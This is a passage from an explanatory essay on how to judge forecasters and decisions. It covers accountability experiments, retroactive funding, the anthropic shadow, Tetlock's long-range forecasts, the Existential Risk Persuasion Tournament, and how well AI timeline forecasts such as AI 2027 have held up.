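Other tests have a similar weakness. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that if a test ends after a fixed time and nearly always passes someone who knows the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster can nearly always pass it too by randomizing forecasts in the right way. A judge can avoid this problem by testing two forecasters together. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in 2008 that if one of the two knows the true probabilities, the judge can identify that one by comparing how much probability each gave to what happened. The comparison fails only if their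 forecasts are nearly the same, and then it matters much less whom the judge picks.

### Rewarding good reasoning

People who favor judging by prospects would reward the reasoning behind a forecast, which doesn't depend on luck. In a study published in 2017, Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, including Mellers and Tetlock, tested this in a ten-month forecasting tournament. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be accountable for their reasoning, their accuracy, both, or neither.

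In the tournament, forecasters accountable for accuracy were more accurate than those accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew over time, although earlier research had suggested that accountability for outcomes tends to make people's judgment worse. But those accountable for reasoning were better at sharing what they knew, which made other people more accurate. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable only for reasoning, and better at sharing what they knew than those accountable only for accuracy.

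These forecasters got regular feedback as questions closed. An executive who makes one acquisition a year gets much less feedback, so paying her by results might not teach her much. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against judging people by their reasoning in jobs where results come slowly.

The usual worry about rewarding reasoning is that people will learn to produce whatever reviewers look for. Accurate forecasters tended to write longer explanations and mention more past cases, but if an employer paid for those habits, anyone could choose a number first, then write more and add a past case. In Baron and Hershey's experiments, people gave physicians higher marks for ordering a useless X-ray, so a physician who wanted good reviews would order it.

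In Holmström's model, if both useful work and paperwork raise the rating a reviewer gives, a strong reward for the rating will produce more of both, and the employer pays for the paperwork. The reviewer can reduce the problem by checking a random sample of decisions in detail, including whether the numbers in the file support the choice. The informativeness principle also suggests keeping some weight on results, because they are evidence about the quality of the work and are hard to fake with good paperwork.

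### Paying for good projects afterwards

Some charitable funders reward projects after they succeed, a practice called retroactive funding. Investors pay the initial costs and hope to earn the reward. Supporters argue that it's easier to see which projects did good than to predict which ones will. The danger is that funders can withhold the reward from a harmful project but usually can't charge anyone for the harm.

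Suppose a project costs $1 million. It has a 50% chance of doing $30 million of harm and a 50% chance of doing $10 million of good. Its expected effect is 0.5 × $10 million − 0.5 × $30 million = −$10 million, so nobody should start it. But if a funder will pay $10 million for the good outcome, an investor can expect a profit of 0.5 × $10 million − $1 million = $4 million. The investor is in much the same position as a fund manager who hides tail risk, since someone else bears the worst losses.

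Some people therefore propose paying for the expected value a project had at the start, however well it turned out. This project would then earn nothing even if it succeeded. But the funder would have to estimate the original odds after learning of the success, when hindsight bias makes the harm seem less likely than it was. A funder who put the chance of harm at 20% instead of 50% would value the project at 0.8 × $10 million − 0.2 × $30 million = $2 million and reward it.

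Independent reviewers could estimate the odds before the project starts. This would prevent hindsight bias, but it would require the difficult predictions that retroactive funding was meant to avoid. As a compromise, reviewers could check in advance only whether a project could do serious harm, and the funder could pay by results for those that pass. This takes less work than a full forecast, but investors would still profit when a project whose danger the reviewers missed happened to turn out well.

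## Judging forecasts and decisions that take decades to play out

A funder who rewards good projects retrospectively may only have to wait a few years to see their results, but a government deciding how much to spend on preventing nuclear war, pandemics or disasters caused by AI can't wait until 2100 to find out whose forecasts were right.

Long horizons weaken every measure because someone who makes 25-year forecasts will see only one or two batches of results in a career, and those results often share a cause. The answers to 50 questions about the world in 2050 might depend mostly on whether the great powers stayed at peace. If every pair of N outcomes has a correlation of r, their average is only as informative as that of N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent outcomes. With a correlation of 0.2, 40 questions are about as informative as 4.5 independent ones.

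Correcting results for difficulty requires a base rate, and events that have never happened don't have a useful one. Prospective measures don't need outcomes, but testing whether they predict accuracy 25 years ahead takes 25 years.

### Twenty quiet years

Suppose Uma thinks there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and Victor thinks it is 0.1%. Over a century, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, by Uma's estimate and about 10% by Victor's.

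Twenty years then pass without a catastrophe. Uma would have given that a chance of 0.99²⁰, or 82%, and Victor 0.999²⁰, or 98%. The quiet years therefore favor Victor by a factor of only 0.98/0.82, or 1.2. Someone who first thought them equally likely to be right should now give Victor a 55% chance of being right. It would take about 330 quiet years to favor him by 20 to 1. A single catastrophe would favor Uma by 10 to 1 in the year it happened.

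A decision that depends on their forecasts will usually not change either. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion a year and halves the chance of a catastrophe that would do $600 billion of damage. It is worth $3 billion a year if Uma is right and $0.3 billion if Victor is. Someone who finds them equally credible should value it at $1.65 billion and pay for it. After twenty years without a catastrophe, that value falls to about $1.53 billion. Stopping would make sense only after about 116 such years.

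By the same arithmetic, the eight decades without a nuclear war since 1945 favor a 0.1% yearly risk over a 1% yearly risk by a factor of about 2. Near misses could add evidence, but people disagree about what counts as one. In a 1997 survey of 34 forecasters, those who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile also tended to think that the Cold War had come very close to nuclear war, with a correlation of about 0.8. Their view of the near misses may have shaped their theory of deterrence, or the reverse.

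### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

Some catastrophes would leave nobody alive to record them. In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the resulting gap in the evidence an "anthropic shadow" and argued that it makes people underestimate the risk of such catastrophes.

Suppose a disaster strikes half of 1,000 inhabited planets and kills everyone on nine-tenths of the planets it strikes. People remain on 550 planets, the 500 it missed and the 50 where some survived. Only 50 of those 550, or 9%, have the disaster in their records, although its true chance was 50%.

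The philosopher Teruji Thomas has argued that this doesn't bias a historical record at all, provided people also count their own survival as evidence. In an older thought experiment by John Leslie that illustrates the point, a firing squad of expert marksmen all miss their prisoner. He should suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could never have observed any other outcome.

Suppose people on one of the planets find no disaster in their records and want to know whether the chance of one was 50% or 5%. If they count their survival as evidence, the chance of being alive with a disaster-free record is 50% at the higher risk and 95% at the lower, which favors the lower risk by a factor of 1.9. If they take their survival for granted, the factor is only about 1.1.

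This hardly matters when the record covers only a few decades. If Uma and Victor were forecasting human extinction, twenty years of survival would favor Victor by a factor of 1.2 on one view and not at all on the other. If they were forecasting a nuclear war that most people would survive, there would be almost no anthropic shadow.

The dispute matters much more for very long records. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the natural risk of extinction were 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about 1 in 500 million, so anyone who counts survival as evidence can practically rule out a constant risk that high. Those who take survival for granted would need other evidence to rule it out, such as how long similar species lasted. Neither approach helps much in estimating the risk from dangers that people created in the last century.

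### How accuracy falls with distance

Tetlock's 2005 study of expert predictions found that accuracy was lower for events further in the future, and that the rate of decline varied with the region, the period and the subject. The study is often cited as proof that nobody can predict events more than a few years ahead, but nearly all its forecasts covered five years or less, so it couldn't show that longer forecasts are useless.

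Tetlock had also asked a few people for longer forecasts, and by 2022 he could score them. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) covers forecasts by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders.

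These were the average Brier scores. The baseline used the actual frequency of the events, which no forecaster could have known in advance.

| Subject and horizon | Share of events that happened | Baseline | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
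| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Scores got worse in both subjects as forecasts looked further ahead, partly because more events had time to happen, which made the questions harder. Skill scores adjust for that difficulty by comparing forecasts with a baseline. The nuclear specialists' advantage over the baseline was about 67% at ten years and 50% at 25. For borders, the advantage fell from about 36% to 12%, and specialists did no better than anyone else. So how quickly forecasting skill declines seems to depend heavily on the subject.

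The nuclear result is the best evidence that anyone can forecast politics 25 years ahead, but it rests on three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues report a very small p-value for the specialists' lead, but they count each country at each horizon as a separate case. North Korea at 10 years and at 25 years are hardly separate cases, so the true uncertainty is larger. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they describe the period as placid.

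The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war over periods of up to a century. On average, specialists put the chance of a war within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. Since no war came, the specialists got better scores. A single war before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists 0.85 and the others 0.73, where lower is better. As Tetlock and colleagues point out, nobody can know whether the yearly risk was 5% and the world was lucky, or the risk was a billion times smaller.

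A judge can still check whether such forecasts are consistent with each other. The specialists' average forecast of a 5% risk per decade compounds to 40% over a century, which matches their average forecast for the century. The others' 13% compounds to 75%, but they gave 42%. This is a rough check, because averages needn't compound exactly when individuals differ. The specialists look more consistent, but the two groups' forecasts for the century are nearly the same, so knowing which group had the better record doesn't help anyone choose between those forecasts.

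Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a 2019 review by Luke Muehlhauser, explains why it is hard to get a much larger sample by using older forecasts. Many are too imprecise to score. His examples include a forecast from 1980 that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. It reached about 6.1 billion, so whether the forecast was right depends on a margin of error that nobody stated. Even precise forecasts can be impossible to check, because, as Muehlhauser notes, a government agency may stop measuring something decades before the forecast about it comes due.

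### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Researchers who start now can at least write better questions. In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. Some were superforecasters, and others were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics.

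According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 (the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years) and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI. Participants argued for months and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

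By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The accuracy of the best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

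AI progressed much faster than either group expected. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the actual result on each of three language-model tests, and to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
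| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four events aren't independent, since the same rapid improvement in language models lies behind all of them. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. If we treat them as a single surprise, the averages of 24.6% and 9.7% favor the experts by only about 2.5 to 1. The right figure is between the two, probably nearer the lower one.

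The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

The institute had hoped that near-term accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to believe. But it found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of each long-run risk. The accurate forecasters didn't lean towards either side, so giving them more weight would barely move the group's estimate. These correlations don't measure whether near-term accuracy predicts long-run accuracy, which nobody can test until more outcomes are known.

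Participants also predicted what others would say, as in reciprocal scoring, which can be scored without knowing outcomes. Those who did so most accurately gave lower probabilities to catastrophe and extinction from every source. If understanding other people's views is a sign of good judgment, that is a reason to lower one's estimate of these risks. But this measure, like proxy scoring, can penalize people whose unusual views are right.

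Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. These people made extreme forecasts only about the long term. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by a result soon. It also fits people who honestly expect the danger to come late.

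The sample of experts was also skewed. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The format of the question also affects the answers. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The format probably affects experts and superforecasters less, but nobody has scored enough forecasts of tiny probabilities to know how much less.

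### Forecasts of when AI will overtake people

Forecasts of when AI will reach various abilities are being tested now. The best-known is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, AI takes over coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

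Kokotajlo's reputation rested partly on a 2021 essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says the essay could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". The blog's author helped write *AI 2027*, so he isn't an independent judge. The essay was also one of many written about AI in 2021, so singling it out afterwards creates a selection effect.

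*AI 2027* was much easier to grade because it predicted numbers for specific dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared its numbers with what happened.

| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a coding test, SWE-bench Verified, by mid-year | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
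| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's head start over its US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The graders estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised this to about 75% in July 2026. The figure depends on how they combine the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58 to 66%, while taking the median of the individual predictions gave 84%, partly because almost half of those were about computing power. A milestone that the scenario placed two years after publication would arrive after 41 months at a pace of 58% and after 29 months at 84%. The graders were assessing their own predictions, but they published the items, so anyone can weight them differently.

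The group's own forecasts were more cautious than the scenario. They also changed a lot, getting later in 2025 and then earlier three times in 2026. The table shows when Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland thought there would be an even chance of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

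| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In August, Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would take until at least October 2070, so a wide range of dates would be consistent with the forecast.

In November they revised their forecasts again, this time for a more demanding milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", which is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now think it will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

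Their main reason was a report by the evaluation group METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI alone was speeding progress up by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They concluded that the model was wrong and looked for the cause. (The 1.7 is itself an estimate. METR wouldn't be surprised if the total speed-up was anything from 1.3 to 3.)

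The group's scenario ran ahead of events in 2025, and its August model lagged behind them. Its three consecutive revisions towards earlier dates could suggest that it reacts too slowly to evidence, because a forecaster who uses evidence fully shouldn't be able to predict which way she will revise next. But if each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time.

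Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks that many people should have changed their forecasts months earlier. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also writes that "past predictive failures are not what is important" and that what matters is what happens next. What happens next is more important, but anyone deciding how much to rely on a new forecast still needs some idea of how accurate the last ones were.

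### Whether a good short-run score should earn long-run trust

Tetlock and colleagues describe optimists about long-range forecasting who argue that a good short-run record deserves some weight, because giving it none would mean being certain that some abrupt break has made the past worthless as a guide. The nuclear specialists' lead at ten years was still there at 25 years. Some near-term predictions are also about steps towards the long-run outcome. If AI can't yet do most coding, for example, it won't be replacing AI researchers next month, so a forecaster who predicts such steps accurately has earned some trust about when that will happen.

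Skeptics reply that people can agree about the next few years but disagree sharply about what follows. Suppose Wendy and Xavier both give an 80% chance that AI will outperform human experts by 2040. Wendy thinks there is a 25% chance of a catastrophe if it does, and Xavier thinks 1%. Their overall forecasts of a catastrophe are therefore 20% and 0.8%, but they will get the same score on every question about AI progress.

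Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who forecast AI's test scores, risks and revenue a year ahead. The median forecast was almost exactly right on two difficult tests, but it put the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. On the tests, people who expected AI to surpass humans at every task by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but a gap that size would appear by chance 39% of the time. Epoch AI notes that someone can expect rapid gains on tests and still think AI will take a long time to surpass humans, if she thinks the tests have little to do with real work.

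The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. Some put it at 20% and the others at 0.12%. The institute asked them to look for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a skeptic would have to see something about 200 times as likely to happen if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and few events before 2030 other than disasters could be such strong evidence.

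Each answer seems right about a different claim. The experts forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters did in the 2022 tournament, which is a reason to take their timelines more seriously. It is only a weak reason to prefer their estimate of extinction risk, because that risk also depends on whether people could control advanced AI systems, which none of the AI results in the table tested.

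More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A yes will favor the experts by 9 to 1, while a no will favor the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1 (0.99/0.91).
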